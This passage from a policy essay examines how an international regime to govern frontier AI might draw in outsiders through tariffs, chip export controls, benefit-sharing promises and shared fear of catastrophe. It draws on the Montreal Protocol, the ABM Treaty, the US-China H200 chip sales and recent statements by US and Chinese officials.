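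Nordhaus answers the moral objection by arguing that an outsider's emissions harm everyone else, so a tariff makes it bear some of the cost of that harm. In his model, the United States does about $16 billion of damage to other countries each year by not participating, and a 2% tariff costs it about $10 billion. Because the penalty is smaller than the damage, it is hard to call extortion. The same argument could justify penalties on a state that builds unsupervised frontier AI or rents computers to developers who do. It does not justify punishing a country that does neither just because it declined to sign.

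The Montreal Protocol also made its penalty easier to accept by giving poorer members more time, paying their costs and sharing control of the fund. In London, the Indian delegate said that the original treaty discriminated against developing countries, but that the amended one met many of their concerns. The amendments had kept the trade ban and made it stricter.

### Minerals and chips as retaliation

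In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and in return the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms it had blacklisted. Retaliation thus got a leading state to withdraw a penalty, at least for a time.

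The same month, China showed that a country can use chips to retaliate without making the most advanced ones. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chip company based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. Carmakers in Europe began to run short of cheap, simple chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

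Members could prepare for retaliation by stockpiling minerals and finding other suppliers, which is one of the purposes of Pax Silica. Retaliation also hurts the country that uses it, because customers who have been cut off will look elsewhere. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and a regime that announced its penalties first would be vulnerable until they were running. It would therefore need to secure its supplies before it threatened any country that controls them.

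### Which states could a penalty move?

A state that wants to host foreign data centres is the easiest to influence. It needs a steady supply of imported chips, earns little from an empty data centre and usually has few ways to retaliate. If the members controlled the chip supply, they could make joining a condition of sale. Refusing to sell would do the members little harm because developers could rent computers in a member state instead.

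A ban on chip sales would barely affect a poor country that buys few chips. Wider trade sanctions would hurt it, but would be hard to justify against a country that poses so little danger. An offer of money, training or reliable electricity would probably do more to persuade it.

Middle powers that train modest models might join or stay out, depending mostly on where the regime set its limit. India or the United Arab Emirates might accept supervision of very large training runs to keep buying American chips. If the limit also banned the models their own companies are building now, the cost of joining would rise much faster than the penalty for staying out, as it did in Nordhaus's model of a climate club with a $100 carbon price.

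The regime's members would do better to pay the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join than to penalize them for staying outside, because the members need what those four sell.

A penalty could persuade a rival that was already close to joining because it feared an AI catastrophe or thought it was losing the race. It would be unlikely to persuade a rival that saw frontier AI as essential to its security. Such a state would have the strongest reason to make its own chips and the most ways to retaliate, and the leader would bear the burden of punishing it for as long as it held out.

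## Could any offer bring in a rival with its own frontier programme?

A rival such as China has the most to give up, the best means of resisting penalties and the strongest reasons to doubt the leader's word. These difficulties add up to an argument that benefit sharing could never persuade it to join:

1. The rival would have to give up its frontier programme before it received most of the benefits.
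2. By the time those benefits were due, the leader might have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could break its promises without paying a price.
3. A promise that the leader can break at no cost is worth little.
4. The rival will therefore not trade its programme for a promise of benefits alone.

This matters even if the rival thinks such an advantage is unlikely. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to give the leader an overwhelming lead. It expects the promised benefits to be worth 300 in that case, and 30 if AI progress is ordinary. It also expects the leader to keep its word 10% of the time with an overwhelming lead and 90% of the time otherwise. Overall, the leader has an 82% chance of keeping its word. But the rival can expect only about 27 on average, less than half the 57 it could expect if the leader always kept its word, because the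 leader is most likely to break the promise when the benefits are largest.

### How well does the argument hold up?

The leader could give a rival cash, lower tariffs or chips before the rival gave anything up. But the largest benefits, such as new medicines and very fast economic growth, would come from AI that nobody has built yet.

The rival could also stop training new models without dismantling anything, so that it could start again if the leader cheated. But its ability to catch up would shrink quickly. If better methods kept cutting the computing power needed by a factor of three a year, and the leader kept them secret, a rival that restarted after two years would need nine times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result. The rival would therefore lose its ability to compete gradually rather than all at once, but much of it would be gone before the largest benefits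 arrived.

Nobody knows whether AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. A better weapon design is no use until factories have built the weapon, which takes time, and spies or satellites may notice the work. A nuclear-armed rival can also threaten to retaliate unless the state leading in AI can destroy or intercept nearly all its missiles. But a defence ministry will plan for the loss of its deterrent even if it thinks this is unlikely.

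A rival that stays out may be no safer, because the leader could gain an overwhelming lead anyway. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75% and China's at 15%. If Beijing concluded from such figures that it would lose the race, joining would be less risky than staying out. It would need to be fairly sure, though, since even a small chance of keeping up could be worth more than a promise it didn't trust. Even then, it might prefer to sabotage the leader's data centres while it still could.

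A promise that the leader could break without penalty can still be worth something if keeping it costs the leader little. A country that had become many times richer could give away 1% of its income without much pain, and a new medicine costs almost nothing to share once invented. Laws, voters or simple decency might then be enough to keep the leader honest. Promises about military power are different, because a leader that could safely disarm its rival might worry about what the rival would do if it recovered.

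The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows how a promise of this second kind can end. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left each vulnerable to the other's retaliation. In 2002 the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice. Russia objected but could do little to stop the withdrawal. The United States was by then far stronger than Russia, but it had nothing like a decisive strategic advantage, and Russia kept its deterrent.

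The pessimistic argument is therefore much stronger for promises about security than for promises about money. A leader might keep some promises, but a government that regards AI as a matter of survival will care most about the ones least likely to last.

### Making the promise harder to break

The leader could share power instead of benefits, for example by handing over model weights. The rival would keep these however far ahead the leader later moved, but it would rely on the leader for each newer version. If the deal collapsed, the rival would also have a much better starting point for competing with the leader.

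The two sides could instead proceed in small, reversible steps. The rival might pause its largest training runs for six months but keep its data centres and staff, while the leader delivered a first instalment of what it had promised. If either side cheated, the other would lose only one instalment. This works as long as the rival could restart and catch up before the leader gained a decisive advantage. If catching up would take a year and the leader is nine months from that advantage, the threat to restart would not deter the leader from cheating. Neither government is likely to know when it has become too late for the rival to catch up. Rewarding pauses could also encourage a government to expand its programme beforehand, so that it had more to bargain with.

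Another possibility is to have a third party hold something valuable. Iran and the United States did this in January 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations and Iran was holding 52 American hostages. The United States transferred nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money once the hostages had left Iran, so neither side had to trust the other to act second.

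An AI leader could deposit money that the rival would receive if the leader broke its word. The deposit would deter cheating only if it were worth more than the leader would gain by cheating. Even $1 trillion, an enormous sum today, would be small to a country that expected to gain $5 trillion a year from controlling the technology. The leader might also be able to take the deposit back by force.

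Mutual inspection could warn the rival before the leader was able to break a promise safely, but it would not make the leader keep that promise. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah. The inspections continued for 13 years. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) separates verification methods that a state can use on its own from those that need the other side's help. A satellite can photograph a large data centre without permission, but an inspector needs the host's cooperation to learn what its chips are doing. A better algorithm may leave no visible sign. Inspection is also useful only while the rival can still act on what it learns.

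Joint control of computing would go further, because neither government could use the shared chips without the other's agreement. It would work only if the shared pool contained most of the relevant chips. If the United States has 75% of the world's capacity and China has 15%, the United States could put four-fifths of its chips in the pool and still keep as many as China has in total. The pool would also need to be spread across several countries, like the data centres in Forethought's design, so that no government could seize all of it.

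All these remedies are meant to ensure that a promise is kept after one side has pulled ahead. Symmetrical limits would instead keep either side from pulling ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt that would do this while letting people keep using current AI. The Soviet Union refused a much less symmetrical offer in 1946, the Baruch Plan, which would have required it to reveal its uranium long before the United States gave up its bombs.

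Under equal limits, China would not have to trust an American project with the future, because there would be no such project. The United States would give up more, since it could no longer use its larger supply of chips to train better models. The limits would fail if one side could train a dangerous system in secret, or if algorithms improved so much that the permitted computing power was enough to train one. The members would also have to decide what would follow the halt. If they had not agreed on a joint project by then, they would face the original problem again, and China would probably have more chips of its own.

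### What happened to the H200 chips

The most recent large American offer to Chinese companies was the right to buy Nvidia's H200, an AI chip one generation behind the best. The United States barred exports of the chip to China until December 2025, when President Trump said that approved customers could buy it. The case shows how Beijing treated valuable technology that came from its main rival with conditions attached, but not what Beijing would want in return for restraining its AI programme, because Washington did not ask it to.

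The United States attached conditions to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia could not ship more than half as many chips to China and Macau as it sold for use in the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips. Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

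By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the two companies had asked to sell, according to congressional committee figures reported in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. But in July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

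Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to develop its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that he thought China was probably many years behind. He may well be right about Beijing's motive, but Chinese companies do seem to have wanted Nvidia's chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports, citing two unnamed sources, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Several internet companies had received about 10,000 each. One source said the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled within a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in late October.

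The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If an eight-chip server cost about $300,000 a year earlier, each chip cost at most $37,500, and $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 at that price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked the sale of most of the stockpile, or the stockpile is smaller than the sources said. The rise in prices is better evidence that demand exceeded supply.

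The American terms of sale probably explain the slow start. Nvidia said that review and licensing took more than half a year, and a company planning a data centre may not be able to wait that long. But those terms cannot explain why chips that had already reached Hong Kong stayed there.

Official discouragement is a much better explanation. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing was approving deliveries individually. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and most of those had to stay outside the mainland. CNA describes an earlier report that officials might let in fewer than 200,000 chips in total for training models, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors. Beijing appears to be protecting a market for its own chipmakers while importing enough foreign chips to keep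 its AI companies competitive.

Distrust would lead to much the same policy. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in an earlier chip, the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Beijing may also have feared that Washington would stop the supply again. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with export rules, so Chinese companies at least will still rely on American chips. The public evidence does not show how much of Beijing's caution comes from distrust and how much from wanting its own industry. The two are hard to separate because a government has more reason to build its own industry if it thinks its supplier is unreliable.

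Anyone in Beijing who had argued this soon had a new example. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, despite existing approvals. It gave no public reason, according to Financial Express. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned in a scandal over his relationship with an executive at a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers.

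### Closing the door to rented chips

The American chip rule of November 2026 also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

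According to National Law Review, the rule counts access through intermediaries and adds together linked data centres that share work. Operators that already serve the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. WilmerHale sees signs of a split within the US government over whether to issue the rule. It also points out that the department had supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests the department doubted that it already had the power.

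Beijing wanted most of the licensed H200s to stay outside the mainland, but Washington now requires authorisation before large numbers of chips outside the mainland can serve Chinese companies. A Chinese company that followed Beijing's instructions could therefore find its foreign chips much harder to use.

The H200 case suggests that a consolidation regime's offer could appeal to a rival's companies without persuading its government, and that Beijing places much less value on anything Washington can take away. Hosted access to a frontier model would be even easier to withdraw than chips, which keep working after shipments stop. China would find an offer more attractive if it reduced its dependence, but such an offer would have to include the things American officials are trying hardest to keep.

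### What Beijing and Washington say

The US and Chinese governments talk about AI. In November 2024 they agreed that people, not AI, should make decisions about nuclear weapons. At a summit in September 2026 they established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

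After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. This understanding restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to develop it. VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so the public has only an American account of it, and nobody has defined a "major" operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He supports the understanding but thinks it needs clear limits, because commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever a machine recommends.

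American officials have been careful to keep these talks separate from any limit on development. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned after the September summit that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins." At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, although he also said people had to watch it carefully.

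Chinese officials speak much more favourably about international governance. In June the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) records that Xi gave a speech in Shanghai in July on building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization the same week. This language would be difficult to reconcile with either an American or a Chinese monopoly on frontier AI.

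In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tested how Beijing would respond to a call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. Under his plan, described in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, outside evaluators would work permanently inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

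Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. But he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, because he thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Anthropic has similarly argued that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so Beijing has another reason to distrust the proposal.

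Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Neither response rules out a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what safety cooperation would look like if the United States wanted it from China while restricting China's access to computing power.

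Chinese scholars have also followed how Washington treats limits on its own use of AI. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026), published by Fudan University in Shanghai, opens with the dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government told agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder how an American project would treat limits requested by a foreign partner.

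### If both sides feared losing control

On the optimistic view, shared fear could persuade a rival to join even if offers of chips and money could not. If the leading state and its rival both thought an uncontrolled AI could destroy them, each would have a strong reason to agree to stop the race, even if the other offered little in return. The rival could also believe the leader's commitment to preventing a loss of control more easily than its promise to share profits, because a loss of control would harm the leader too.

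There are some signs of such fear. The head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. In Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in signing a statement that proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. At the United Nations in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). These are only statements, though, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in the same week as the UN declaration.

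After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American models at reasoning, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that collaboration was the rational American response to China's progress. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues that an AI race would have no winners, and that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington raises the risk of a conflict, possibly over Taiwan. If neither country can get far enough ahead to be safe, each has less to gain from racing and more to gain from a deal.

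The earlier example gives a rough idea of how much a rival would have to fear a catastrophe before it joined. The rival would give up 110 by joining and lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If the deal offered modest benefits, worth 5 after allowing for broken promises, joining would have to cut the probability of a catastrophe by more than 10.5 percentage points. With two equally dangerous projects, the rival would have to think that each had about a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, or nearly 23% together. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that advanced AI could end humanity within 30 years. If the two projects together carried a 20% risk, closing one would reduce it by only about 9.4 points, and the rival would need benefits worth about 16. The units are arbitrary, but the rival would probably have to fear a catastrophe strongly or value its own programme less.

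Fear of a catastrophe may also fail to bring a rival in if the rival mostly fears the leader's project. Suppose a government thinks its own project has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and the leader's has a 15% chance. Closing its own project would lower the total risk by less than 3 points, while closing the leader's would lower it by more than 14. The leader might believe the reverse. Both governments could be very frightened and still disagree about who should stop. Limits on both projects would be easier to agree on, because closing both would remove more than 17 points of risk whichever government was right.

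This disagreement would be natural, because the danger depends partly on how developers build AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But people who think they are more careful than their competitors can easily conclude that they should be the ones to continue. Evidence that both countries trusted, perhaps from joint research or a shared accident investigation, would do more to settle the disagreement than separate warnings. The incident channel could eventually carry such evidence if the two governments agreed on what to report.

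### What would bring the United States into a regime it did not lead?

If China had the only permitted frontier project and offered Americans new medicines and hosted access to its best model in return for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google closing theirs, any American president would probably refuse. Washington would ask for a copy of the weights on American soil, inspectors inside Chinese data centres, a veto over dangerous new systems and enough chips to restart its own programme. American officials who want China to accept less would have to explain why China should be more trusting than they would be in its place.

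The United States has sometimes stayed out of agreements that it could not control or that restricted its armed forces. A treaty needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 and has never approved the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A treaty to join a regime led by other countries would need the same majority.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging example. The United States ratified it in April 1997, days before it took effect, accepted international inspections, and by July 2023 had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. The treaty applied the same ban to every member. It also restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, and American chemical companies campaigned for ratification partly because they expected to lose exports if the United States did not join. But Congress had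 already ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in the 1980s, so joining meant giving up little that the United States still wanted, whereas few people in Washington think of frontier AI as something the country no longer wants.

Other countries could press Washington by withholding the chips, equipment and rare earths that American companies need, or by closing their markets to those companies, though this would be difficult for countries that depend on American military protection. If China pulled ahead, some Americans might prefer a deal, but anyone who fears a Chinese lead as Amodei does would have a strong reason to race harder before accepting one.

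American public opinion could affect whether the United States joins more than foreign pressure could. josefely cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. A president who shared those views would still find it much easier to defend equal limits, with American inspectors in China, than membership in a project run from Beijing.
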